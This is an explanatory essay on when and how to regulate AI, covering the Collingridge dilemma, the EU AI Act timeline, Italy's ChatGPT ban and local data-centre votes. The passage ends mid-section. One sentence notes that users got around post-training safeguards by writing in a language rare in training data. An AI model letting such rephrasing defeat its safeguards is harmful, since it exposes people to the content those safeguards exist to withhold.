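# Regulating AI before or after deployment, and whether society can shape its adoption

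## What does it mean for a technology to outpace its governance?

The regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) covers the laws, standards and enforcement that governments use to try to limit the harm AI systems do while keeping their benefits. Much of the debate is about timing. Some people want developers to meet safety rules before deployment, which means before they make a system available for real work, either to the public or to selected customers. Others would let people use new systems first and leave courts, regulators and developers to fix the problems that turn up. Scholars and officials had the same debate earlier about cars, medicines and nuclear power, and most of the vocabulary used for AI comes from those debates.

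### One tool, from training to dependence

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, uses OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT to explain the difference between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model that processes text, images and audio, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window and web access. Developers publish little about how they make their most advanced models, so outsiders have only a general idea of the early stages of such a product.

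Developers start by collecting a huge number of examples from across the internet, cleaning them and discarding what they do not want. Changes are easy to make at this stage. A developer that leaves material on biological threats out of the training data can keep the model from learning it. Governments also have some influence here, through copyright and privacy law and through policies on who may buy advanced chips.

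Next comes pre-training, in which the model picks up patterns from that data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars in total. A developer that regrets a choice about the data must either spend much of that money again or try to correct the model in post-training, by rewarding outputs it likes and penalising those it does not. Post-training needs far less computing but a good deal of human labour. It is also less dependable than leaving unwanted material out of the data. Users have got around such safeguards simply by writing in a language that was rare in the training data.

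A company may put an AI system to real work internally before releasing it to the public. The system is easier to stop during this internal deployment than after release, because no customer has yet built anything on it. But only the developer can act at this stage, since a regulator cannot ask for changes to a system it does not know about. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer to the public, and that outsiders can see very little of them.

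How much control a company keeps over a model after release depends on how it released it. OpenAI offers ChatGPT as an online service, so it can still retrain the model, add a filter or withdraw the product. A company that releases a model with open weights lets anyone download the learned numbers that make up the model, and gives up most of this control. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

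Adoption comes next, as people and organisations take up a tool and work out how to use it. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, at least 700 million people a week were using leading AI systems, and other firms were building products such as customer-service chatbots on the same few models. Adoption gradually turns into dependence. Applications in healthcare, finance and education now rely on a small number of models, so a fault in one model can spread through all the applications built on it, and a repair interrupts the work of everyone who relies on them. OpenAI could still edit ChatGPT's software about as easily as before, but the edit would now disrupt many other people, and a regulator who orders it will have to answer to them.

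### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this pattern, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He reasoned that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know what the harms are and be able to change the technology, but they can seldom do both at once. When a technology is new, they can change it but do not know enough to justify doing so. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow".

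*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, manufacturers and governments could easily have altered the car's design or the rules for its use, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today anyone can see those effects, but the car has become very hard to change. Collingridge called the 1908 situation the prediction horn of the dilemma and today's the control horn.

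The second horn rests on lock-in, the state in which investment, habit and dependence make a technology costly to change. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, collect the causes that he gave for it across several books:

- Entrenchment. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many others.
- Competition. Once rival firms or countries have all staked their future on one line of development, they compete to do it better and stop looking at alternatives.
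- Dogmatism. Experts who work for the large organisations behind a technology tend to be optimistic about it, and secrecy or weak scrutiny protects them from criticism.
- Scale. Long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure make a technology cheap to run when the original decision was right, and ruinous to correct when it was wrong. Collingridge found these traits in nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

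He also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Electricity planners fear a shortage, so they build for a high forecast of demand. Consumers then use more because supply is plentiful, and the forecast comes true. The planners conclude that they were right to build, and nobody learns whether a smaller or more dispersed system would have worked as well.

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, fits this list only partly. Training one takes a great deal of capital and very specialised infrastructure, but a company can update a chatbot on its own servers much faster than a utility can rebuild a reactor. Entrenchment and competition probably lock in a product like ChatGPT more than the machinery itself does.

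Collingridge did not believe that better forecasting would resolve the dilemma. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows by exposing mistakes, and he assumed that many decisions about technology would turn out wrong. He therefore favored corrigible decisions, meaning that if one is a mistake, people can discover the error and undo the damage quickly and at little expense. In practice, this means monitoring a technology for as long as it is in use, keeping several technical options available, and preferring many small units to a few huge ones. Where nobody can estimate what a remedy would cost, it means choosing the option with the lower fixed costs, so that less money is lost if the choice was bad. Collingridge knew that flexibility has drawbacks, including lost economies of scale, but thought them worth accepting.

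It is harder to say how much a developer should spend on catching errors. Croy points out that nobody in 1908 could have worked out the cost of monitoring the air for car exhaust, because nobody knew there was anything to monitor. A developer cannot spend its whole budget on catching errors, and to choose a sensible share it needs at least a rough forecast of how bad they will be. Collingridge had given up on such forecasts. The objection seems right, but it limits the remedy more than it refutes it. Croy ends by recommending that developers always keep some correctable options among those they pursue.

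Genus and Stirling's criticism is more political. Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to share in decisions about it, and even wrote of disparate interest groups that would each hold a veto. But he never explained how to determine who is affected, how to include them, or how they would get their way against much more powerful interests. This matters for AI because a decision can be technically correctable and still go uncorrected if nobody with a grievance has the standing to insist on a change. Genus and Stirling also doubt that small steps suit problems such as climate change, which call for large changes quickly.

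### What the pacing problem runs together

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on the technology-policy blog Technology Liberation Front, Adam Thierer links the problem to the Collingridge dilemma and partly blames governments that have grown too dysfunctional to adapt. The term covers at least three separate claims: that law is slow, that officials lack knowledge, and that they lack power. Any of these can be true without the others, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

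Slowness is the easiest to show. The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, Bengio and colleagues write, while a major law takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. A rule can become outdated in that time. For instance, some rules base a developer's duties on how much computing it used to train a model. Developers have since found that letting a model compute for longer when it answers a question can also improve results, and a training threshold does not count that extra computing.

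Late regulation can still work, however. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article on environmental and safety regulation, Parson acknowledges that rich countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up. But they did clean them up, and he finds the same pattern of delay and recovery across much of environmental law. He counts this pattern as a success only if the environment doesn't suddenly collapse or suffer irreversible damage in the meantime.

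The claim about knowledge combines two problems. The first is that some facts about AI are unknown to everyone. Researchers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular output, and developers cannot always predict what a new model will do. Officials are no worse off than anyone else here, and only research will help. The second is that developers know things officials do not, such as what went into the training data, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests. A disclosure law could close much of that gap without any scientific advance. New technologies also do not always bring unknown risks. Parson observes that a novel industrial process may emit a familiar pollutant, which regulators already know how to handle. Some AI harms are also familiar, such as fraud committed with a letter drafted by a chatbot.

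Parson divides the power to control a technology into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. His account of civilian nuclear energy shows that this power can be considerable even when knowledge of the risks is poor. Engineers found it very hard to calculate the chance of a severe reactor accident, since such accidents are rare and have complicated causes. He argues that control was still fairly good because the danger was confined to a small number of plants with competent operators, and designers could build in several layers of protection. Many people would dispute this favorable view of the industry's record, as he acknowledges. Frontier AI models are similar in that few companies make them, but their users are everywhere, and Parson counts diffuse, loosely defined technological capabilities among the hardest risks to manage.

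Officials may also hold back for reasons other than ignorance or a lack of legal authority. Shen's *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, a conference abstract by a law professor in Shanghai, argues that rivalry between states makes the Collingridge dilemma worse, because governments that treat AI as a contest for security and market advantage shape their own rules to win it and learn less from one another's. The abstract presents no data, but it identifies a cause that neither faster lawmaking nor better information would remove.

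### Who has to prove what

Lawyers classify regulation by when it applies. Ex ante regulation requires a company to meet certain duties before it builds, releases or uses a product. Ex post regulation relies on liability, enforcement and correction after harm has appeared.

A separate question is who carries the burden of proof while the evidence is thin. Under the precautionary principle, possible serious harm justifies restriction before there is proof, so the developer must show that the product is safe enough. Under permissionless innovation, which Thierer defends, anyone may try a new technology without prior approval unless critics show serious harm. Each is a default for when neither side can prove its case, which is the usual situation early in a technology's life.

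The timing of a rule and its burden of proof tend to go together, but not always. A law that requires a company to publish its test results before release is ex ante, but it lets the company release the product whatever the results are. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly distinguishes measures that take effect when new evidence of risk appears from measures that require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model.

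Most real regimes mix these approaches, and medicines are one example. *Between Permission and Protection* (Larouche and Yu, 2025) treats them as the clearest case of what it calls the protective approach. Before selling a new drug, a company must run laboratory, animal and human trials, often over many years, to show that the drug is safe and effective and can be manufactured to a consistent quality. Selling a drug without authorisation can lead to fines or criminal penalties. Regulators accept the delay because they most want to avoid approving a harmful product.

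Drug regulation also continues after a medicine goes on sale, because wider use reveals effects that controlled trials missed. The company must keep monitoring the drug and report what it finds, and the authorities can issue a public warning, recall the drug or withdraw it completely. This oversight matters because adverse reactions to medicines still kill around 200,000 people a year in the European Union, according to an estimate cited by Larouche and Yu.

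Two features of medicines regulation carry over badly to AI. It needs a legal definition of a medicine, and companies already spend heavily on lawyers to get their products classified in the way that suits them. A general-purpose model would be much harder to classify, because it may answer a medical question and draft a contract in the same minute. A recall also works only if someone can still reach the product, which is possible with a pill or an online chatbot but not with open weights.

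### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage. The review attributes the dilemma to gaps in the science and to information that companies keep to themselves, and it does not recommend which risk to take. Collingridge worried mostly about technologies that people could no longer change, but the evidence dilemma also includes the risk that bad rules become hard to change.

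In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, two scholars of technology governance, argue that the choice between regulating early and waiting is a false one. It would be a real dilemma only if governments had a single attempt, they argue, but governments can amend their rules. They expect early rules to focus on the wrong risks. In the first days of steam railways, the authorities worried that passengers would die for lack of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded. They don't think waiting is neutral either, because a decision not to act also shapes what happens next. They in effect apply Collingridge's advice about technology to the law, saying that governments should write rules on the assumption that they contain mistakes and set up the means to find them.

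They acknowledge that agreement on a rule is hard to win and that institutions prefer stability, so rules often outlive the evidence for them. Revision can also worry a rule's supporters. For example, when the European Commission announced that it would revise the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, before all of it had come into force, the groups that had fought for the law feared that American pressure was undoing protections they had only just won.

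## Can a society change how AI tools are adopted?

People try to influence how a technology is adopted through laws, union contracts, professional licences, workplace policies and local votes. Historians of technology have long argued over how much difference these make. If adoption would happen the same way whatever people did, it would hardly matter whether AI is regulated before or after deployment.

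### Determinism, social shaping and momentum

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society mostly adapts to the result. Few historians defend it in that form, but politicians often reason this way. In Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*, two North Carolina legislators object to local pauses on data centres, the large computing sites that run AI systems. They warn that the "AI revolution is not waiting on us to sort out our zoning disputes", and that Virginia or another country will build whatever North Carolina refuses. Rania Masri, an environmental campaigner in the same state, disagrees. She says people keep hearing that data centres are inevitable, and that the spread of local pauses proves otherwise.

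Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the history of the bicycle to argue against determinism in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). Athletic young men liked the early high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and a little dangerous, while women and older riders thought it unsafe. Manufacturers tried many designs to suit these groups. Air-filled tyres were originally meant to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at them until riders who used them started winning. In their account, a design becomes standard when the groups that matter to its makers stop disagreeing about what it is for.

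In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner considered who gains from a design. One of his examples was a mechanical tomato harvester that researchers developed at the University of California. It suited large farms, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner thought the machine reflected the researchers' years of work on the problems of large agricultural businesses, rather than a plot against small growers.

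Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, thought that social shaping best describes a technology's early years and determinism its later ones. As a system acquires factories, investors, trained staff and loyal customers, it gains what Hughes called technological momentum, and society increasingly adapts to it. This is close to Collingridge's lock-in, though Hughes paid more attention to the people whose skills and careers depend on the system. He thought a mature system could still change direction if many of its parts came under pressure at once.

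If Hughes is right, attempts to influence AI should work best on things not yet built and uses that have not become habits.

### How far adoption has got

By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023, a year after its launch, and 800 million in October 2025. Businesses have adopted AI more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's survey, about 18% of firms reported using AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. Large companies are ahead of the rest. The consultancy McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

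These figures are consistent, partly because they count different things. Someone who asks ChatGPT for one recipe a week is a weekly user, whereas a firm may have to change how a whole department works before it can say it is scaling agents. A firm may also truthfully report that it does not use AI even though its employees use a chatbot on their own phones.

Organisations also have to do much more than individuals to adopt an AI tool. A person can open a free account, but a hospital has to decide which records the system may read, who checks its output and who is responsible for mistakes, and then train its staff. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies spent heavily on computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, but this raised productivity only where they also reorganised work, taught new skills and let more people make decisions.

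Hundreds of millions of people already use ChatGPT habitually, but organisations are still deciding many of the terms on which they will use AI. Unions, professional regulators and employers can therefore still influence more than one would expect from the ChatGPT figures alone.

### Contracts and licences

The Writers Guild of America, which represents American film and television writers, won some of the first binding limits on generative AI after a 148-day strike in 2023 over AI and other issues. Under the agreement that ended the strike, a studio cannot require a writer to use tools like ChatGPT, and it must tell the writer if any material it provides came from AI. Writers may use such tools if the studio agrees.

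The most valuable clause was probably the one that protects pay. Studios pay less for a rewrite than for an original script, so a studio could have generated a poor first draft with a chatbot and hired a writer at the lower rate to fix it. The agreement prevents this because AI output does not count as literary or source material under its terms. We don't know how often studios would otherwise have tried this, so the contract is better evidence of what a union can obtain than of how an industry behaves afterwards. It binds only the companies that signed it, and it left open whether studios may train models on writers' scripts.

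The writers had leverage because they could stop production. Licensed professions can rely on the state, which already decides who may practise. In August 2025, Illinois used that power to pass a law that forbids companies from offering therapy by AI alone and licensed therapists from leaving therapeutic decisions to AI. Therapists can still use AI for administrative work such as scheduling. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

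The Associated Press reported the following month that some therapy apps had blocked users in states with such laws, while others had changed nothing and were waiting for legal clarity. Many of these laws did not cover general-purpose chatbots, because their makers do not market them as therapy. A person in Illinois can therefore still describe a panic attack to ChatGPT. The law does more to restrict products sold as therapists than to change the habit of confiding in a chatbot, which may well be more common than using those products.

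### Rules on particular uses

China came closer to regulating how people habitually use AI. Its rules on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. Shortly beforehand, the *South China Morning Post* reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* that two of the country's largest technology companies would withdraw a feature people were already using.

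That is some evidence against the idea that influence over a technology fades as it spreads, because a government that can compel the provider does not have to persuade the users. However, the news report covers only what the companies planned, not whether people gave up artificial companions or found them elsewhere.

California's 2026 ban on AI-only firing decisions is much narrower. Employers may still buy software that scores their staff, but a person must take part in any decision to dismiss someone. How much this protects workers depends on whether managers examine each case or just approve the software's output. It is too early to know which will be more common.

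### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Governments can also block a tool completely. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. Because the block was sudden and applied only in Italy, economists could treat it as a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for one group but not for a similar one.

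Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied about 8,200 people in Italy, Austria and France who use GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They used a design called difference-in-differences:

effect of the ban = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

The subtraction removes anything that affected all three countries during those days. The remaining difference is the effect of the ban, provided that Italian programmers would otherwise have followed the same path as those in the other two countries.

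In the first two working days of the ban, Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50% less likely to release a new version of their software. The average chance of a release on any given day was only 2.4%, so this was a fall of about 1.2 percentage points. The difference disappeared on the following working days. Broader measures of these users' output showed no significant fall, and users who listed no organisation showed no effect.

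The economists later replaced this paper with a larger one that reached a different conclusion. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and counted a wider range of work in the four days before and the four days after the ban. It found no significant overall change in the amount or quality of output, although Italians closed fewer issues (reports of bugs and other problems in a project).

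Less experienced users, whom Kreitmeir and Raschky defined as people with accounts created in 2017 or later, did more. On the first two working days, they were about 10% more likely to record some productive activity, and project owners accepted a larger share of their suggested changes. After correcting for the number of outcomes tested, the evidence for better quality holds up well, but the evidence for greater quantity becomes weaker. ChatGPT may have been giving beginners faulty code that took a long time to fix, or it may have distracted them, but Kreitmeir and Raschky could not tell which.

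*Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of the same ban, estimates that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately afterwards. Because the results differ so much, the effect on output is uncertain, and it was probably small. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool made for writing code, stayed available throughout, which would have reduced any loss.

The evidence that people got around the ban is more consistent. Many Italians started searching for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that these searches rose by 52 points on a 0-to-100 index on the first working day, and by an average of about 21 points over the week. The use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to an anonymous network, rose by about 9%. These figures don't measure how many people reached ChatGPT. Many employers forbid these tools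 on work computers, so the ban may have been more effective in offices than at home.

Italy lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. The company had added an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. The ban did little to stop determined Italians from using ChatGPT through a VPN, but it got OpenAI to make changes that no individual user could have obtained alone.

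### An employer's order to use AI

Employers usually push in the opposite direction. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers with a goal of doubling productivity through AI within twelve months. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use.

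He and colleagues obtained the company's records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They measured how each developer's output changed after the developer first used AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use did not change. This is the Italian design, except that the developers started using AI at different times.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Very little changed when the email went out. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using the tools, and then kept rising with use. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. They cannot attribute the rest of the doubling to AI, and it may reflect other changes across the company in those months. Two alternative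 methods give smaller effects, neither of which is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows over time.

The order's own effect is hard to judge because Claude Code, which became the company's main AI tool, arrived at about the same time, and many developers might have adopted it anyway. Even with free tools and a public target, 113 of the 564 developers in the main sample never used either of the tracked tools, although some may have left before the tools arrived. Output rose by 44% in collections of code that the company had started since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, which could be due to chance. Even when an executive sets a date for adoption, people need months of practice, and the tool may not suit an old product.

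The order also affected how changes were reviewed, which its target did not measure. Each reviewer faced about twice as many changes. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%.

None of this obviously lowered quality. For example, developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before. He and his colleagues warn that such measures miss outages and code that will be hard to maintain later. Their company was also unusually well suited to AI, so other employers should probably expect smaller gains. But the case shows how the terms of adoption can change without anyone planning it. The executive set a target for the number of merged changes, and human checking declined as that number rose.

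### Votes on data centres

In the United States, the most visible attempt to influence AI in 2026 was a series of local votes on data centres. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures, and Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 40 results in favour of limits. Voters passed 27 restrictions, including five full bans and twelve partial bans, some of which applied only to large sites. The others included six-month pauses, zoning rules, financial guarantees and requirements that voters approve certain projects. Voters also rejected 13 proposals that favoured data centres. Two of the 27 restrictions and seven of the 13 rejected proposals were non-binding. By mid-November, 46 of the year's 47 measures had produced results in favour of limits, according to McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers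 in 2026*.

The breakdown of the measures does not support the claim in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) that voters everywhere but one town either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. Still, an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

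Many of these voters were thinking more about electricity bills than chatbots. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that people in the state, where more than 200 data centre projects are planned or under construction, also complained about noise, pollution, water use and secretive local officials. According to the same article, projects with permits are likely to go ahead largely as planned, but later ones will probably face more difficulty.

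This is partly because state law often protects approvals that a developer already holds, as National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* explains, and because many of the new measures apply only above a size limit or for a fixed period. Limits on new sites can also make existing ones more valuable, because their owners face less competition and may be able to charge higher rents.

The effect of a vote can also depend on officials who don't want to act on it. Residents of a township in Adams County, Ohio, spent most of 2026 trying to pause construction of an Amazon data centre. They formed a zoning committee, wrote rules and won the vote on 3 November. At the next meeting, the committee asked the township's trustees for a one-year pause, but the trustees took no action and left by the back door while residents shouted at them, according to WCPO's *Adams County data center moratorium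 hits trustee roadblock during raucus meeting*. Amazon's lawyers had already given notice that the company would seek permission to continue under the new rules, citing its contracts and the money it had spent on the site.

Several firms have tried to measure the effect of local pauses on data centre construction as a whole. Before the November votes, the research firm SemiAnalysis checked the pauses against project records. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that about 21 gigawatts (GW) of planned capacity, measured by electrical power needed, lay in areas with a pause, but the firm expected delays to only 2.3 GW. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. SemiAnalysis forecast that 38 GW would open nationwide in 2027. The count left out a separate, statewide halt to permits in Texas.

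SemiAnalysis found that a pause works only if it covers the right land, is in force when the developer needs a permit and leaves no way around it. Michigan's 45 local pauses affected almost no planned capacity. A Pennsylvania township had more success by adopting its pause before a developer had filed for approval, which delayed the decision until the next year. Hughes would have predicted this, because the township acted while the project was still a plan, though the developer has not given up.

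After the election, Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* counted nine states whose governor or governor-elect had imposed or promised a pause. Rystad Energy's post-election forecast, *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), still shows only small delays. Even if the pauses last an extra year, Rystad expects 170 GW of installed capacity at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW.

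The two forecasts differ mostly because Cleanview counts everything that developers have announced, while Rystad expects them to build well under half of it. Only 16% of the capacity Rystad expects still needs approval. Rystad thinks the more lasting change will be in what developers pay. Virginia, for instance, will require them to commit to 14 years of grid service and to put up as much as $1.5 million in security per megawatt. Both companies sell data to people with an interest in these projects, but the prediction about costs is plausible because most of the winning candidates had promised to make data centres pay their own costs, and few had promised to stop them.

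Voters in two towns, by contrast, sided with data centres. Greenwood (2026) reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that Harwood, North Dakota, rejected stricter reviews of large developments by 325 votes to 105. Platt (2026) reports in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* that voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds in December for a data centre already under construction.

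The Harwood result is weak evidence of momentum. Harwood had also approved a large data centre in 2025, but the measure would not have affected that project, and the mayor objected to calling the result a referendum on data centres. Adams County residents also had a project nearby, and they voted for limits.

### Whether AI spreads, or on what terms

None of these efforts stopped a general-purpose AI tool from spreading. Italy came closest, and its ban lasted less than a month. The data centre votes have even less influence over use, because people who vote to keep a data centre out of their town can still use a chatbot that runs in another state. A national shortage of computing power could slow adoption by raising prices, but the delays so far look too small to have that effect. The Economist's Archie Hall, whom Tom's Hardware cites, guesses that local opposition affects where companies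 build more than whether they build.

Societies can change the terms on which AI tools are adopted, so it would be a mistake to conclude that determinism is right. The Writers Guild changed who decides whether a script involves AI. Italy changed what OpenAI had to offer its users, and Virginia is changing who pays for the grid. People care about these terms at least as much as about the number of users.

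The line between deciding whether a tool is used and deciding how it is used also depends on what counts as the tool. Illinois did not stop chatbots, but it pushed some therapy apps out of the state. China's rules led two companies to withdraw a kind of product. For someone who relied on one of those products, the rules decided whether they could use it at all.

Societies have occasionally given up a whole technology. Italy closed its nuclear power stations after a referendum in 1987. It had only a few, each in a known place and controlled by a company the state could command. A state has fewer such points of control over a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, and almost none over a model with open weights. Control over AI seems strongest where a single provider can remove a feature or a project still needs a permit, and weakest where millions of people use a tool privately and could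 regain access if it were taken away.

Only the Italian ban and the software company have been studied with careful before-and-after comparisons against a control group, and both studies cover programmers. For the union contract and the Illinois and Chinese rules, there are provisions and news reports but no good measure of what people did afterward.

### Who has no say

Winner later criticised Pinch and Bijker's approach for focusing mainly on the groups that influenced a design. In *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993), he asked about people who had no say in a technology but would have to live with it. Genus and Stirling made a similar criticism of Collingridge, and it applies to every way of shaping adoption described here.

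The Writers Guild could bargain because its members were organised and hard to replace. A freelance translator or a call-centre worker without a union has no comparable negotiation to join. At the software company, an executive chose the target and engineers could decide how much to use the tools, but the customers who depend on the software had no say in how much of it a human should check. Illinois decided through elected legislators, which gave patients only an indirect voice. Some of those patients may have used a therapy app because they could not afford a therapist.

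Local votes give residents a more direct say, and the side that spends more does not always win. Mother Jones cites a campaign group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1, but they lost nearly everywhere. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, which are possible only where the law allows them and open only to people who live in the area holding the vote. A family in the next county may pay higher electricity bills because of a data centre but have no vote on it.

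Race and income also affect who is harmed by data centres. Mother Jones reports that companies are more likely to put them in communities of colour, though it gives no figure. In Memphis, Tennessee, Black-led groups challenged the pollution from a site owned by Elon Musk's company xAI and the lack of public oversight of the site. They wanted protection from the pollution and a say in whether companies build such facilities in their neighbourhoods at all.

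Isabelle Freiling, who studies science communication at the University of Utah, argued for broad public debate about AI rules in an interview with the broadcaster KSL, because AI affects groups differently and harms some of them. She also thought debate would make the rules more legitimate, and compared leaving them to AI companies with letting Exxon decide how to regulate oil. Her proposal would include people who have no say through contracts or local ballots. But a debate can't bind anyone, and the residents of Adams County had already won a vote when their trustees walked out.

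## How far does lawmaking lag behind AI?

Local votes and union contracts can change the terms on which people use AI, but only national or EU-wide law can set duties for every developer in a large market. Such laws take years, and the number depends on the start and end dates used, because a government may propose a law long before a parliament passes it, and companies may not have to obey it until long after that.

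### The AI Act's calendar

The lag is relatively easy to measure for the EU's AI Act because the law's timetable is public. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended use. It would ban a few uses and put duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants.

This scheme depended on each system having a purpose that a regulator could identify. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and the proposal contained no rules for such models. Negotiators had begun to discuss them before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the release made the rules for them one of the most contested parts of the law. The final text has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for developers of models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

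The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists when each part applies. The last column here shows the number of completed months since the proposal.

| Date | Event | Months |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the law | 31 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses apply | 45 |
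| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| August 2026 | Enforcement starts for the rules that already apply | 63 |
| December 2027 | Duties apply to high-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing | 79 |
| August 2028 | Duties apply to high-risk AI in products the EU already regulates | 87 |

The high-risk duties were due in August 2026 and August 2027. A set of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists several deadlines that European institutions and governments had missed. A code of practice for general-purpose models came out in July 2025 instead of May. Only a few countries had told the Commission their main contact point for supervision, a year after the deadline for choosing their authorities. The Commission had still not published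 its final guidance on reporting serious incidents.

The technical standards that show companies how to meet their legal duties in practice were also late, according to the Council of the European Union's text of the Omnibus. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the Commission first wanted the new dates to be the latest the duties could start, with an earlier start if the standards were ready. The final law fixes the dates, which makes planning easier for companies but means that faster work on standards will not bring the duties forward.

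The technology's novelty explains less of this delay than one might expect. The rules for general-purpose models were added late, yet they applied 32 months after ChatGPT's release. The high-risk duties will apply last, although they mostly concern uses that officials had already identified in 2021.

The EU also changed the law quickly when it wanted to. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to publication. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators separated it from a larger package and fast-tracked it so the postponement would take effect before the August 2026 deadline. Postponing a duty is easier than writing one, but the Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission identified this gap in a review in May 2026, and the ban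 has applied since 2 December. The ban was probably easier to agree on because few people would defend such systems.

### What doubles while a bill is pending

A simple formula gives some idea of how much a technology can change in the meantime. If a measure of capability doubles every *d* months, then over a legislative process of *T* months it grows by a factor of

2^(T/d)

If a bill takes 24 months, a metric that doubles every 7 months grows about 11-fold in that time, and one that doubles every 4 months grows 64-fold. The 16-month delay to the AI Act corresponds to about 5-fold growth at the slower rate and 16-fold at the faster one.

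These rates roughly match the growth of the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. A model then attempts the same tasks many times, and METR fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *b* is how steeply the success rate falls, and *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. A one-hour horizon therefore means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model may finish them in minutes.

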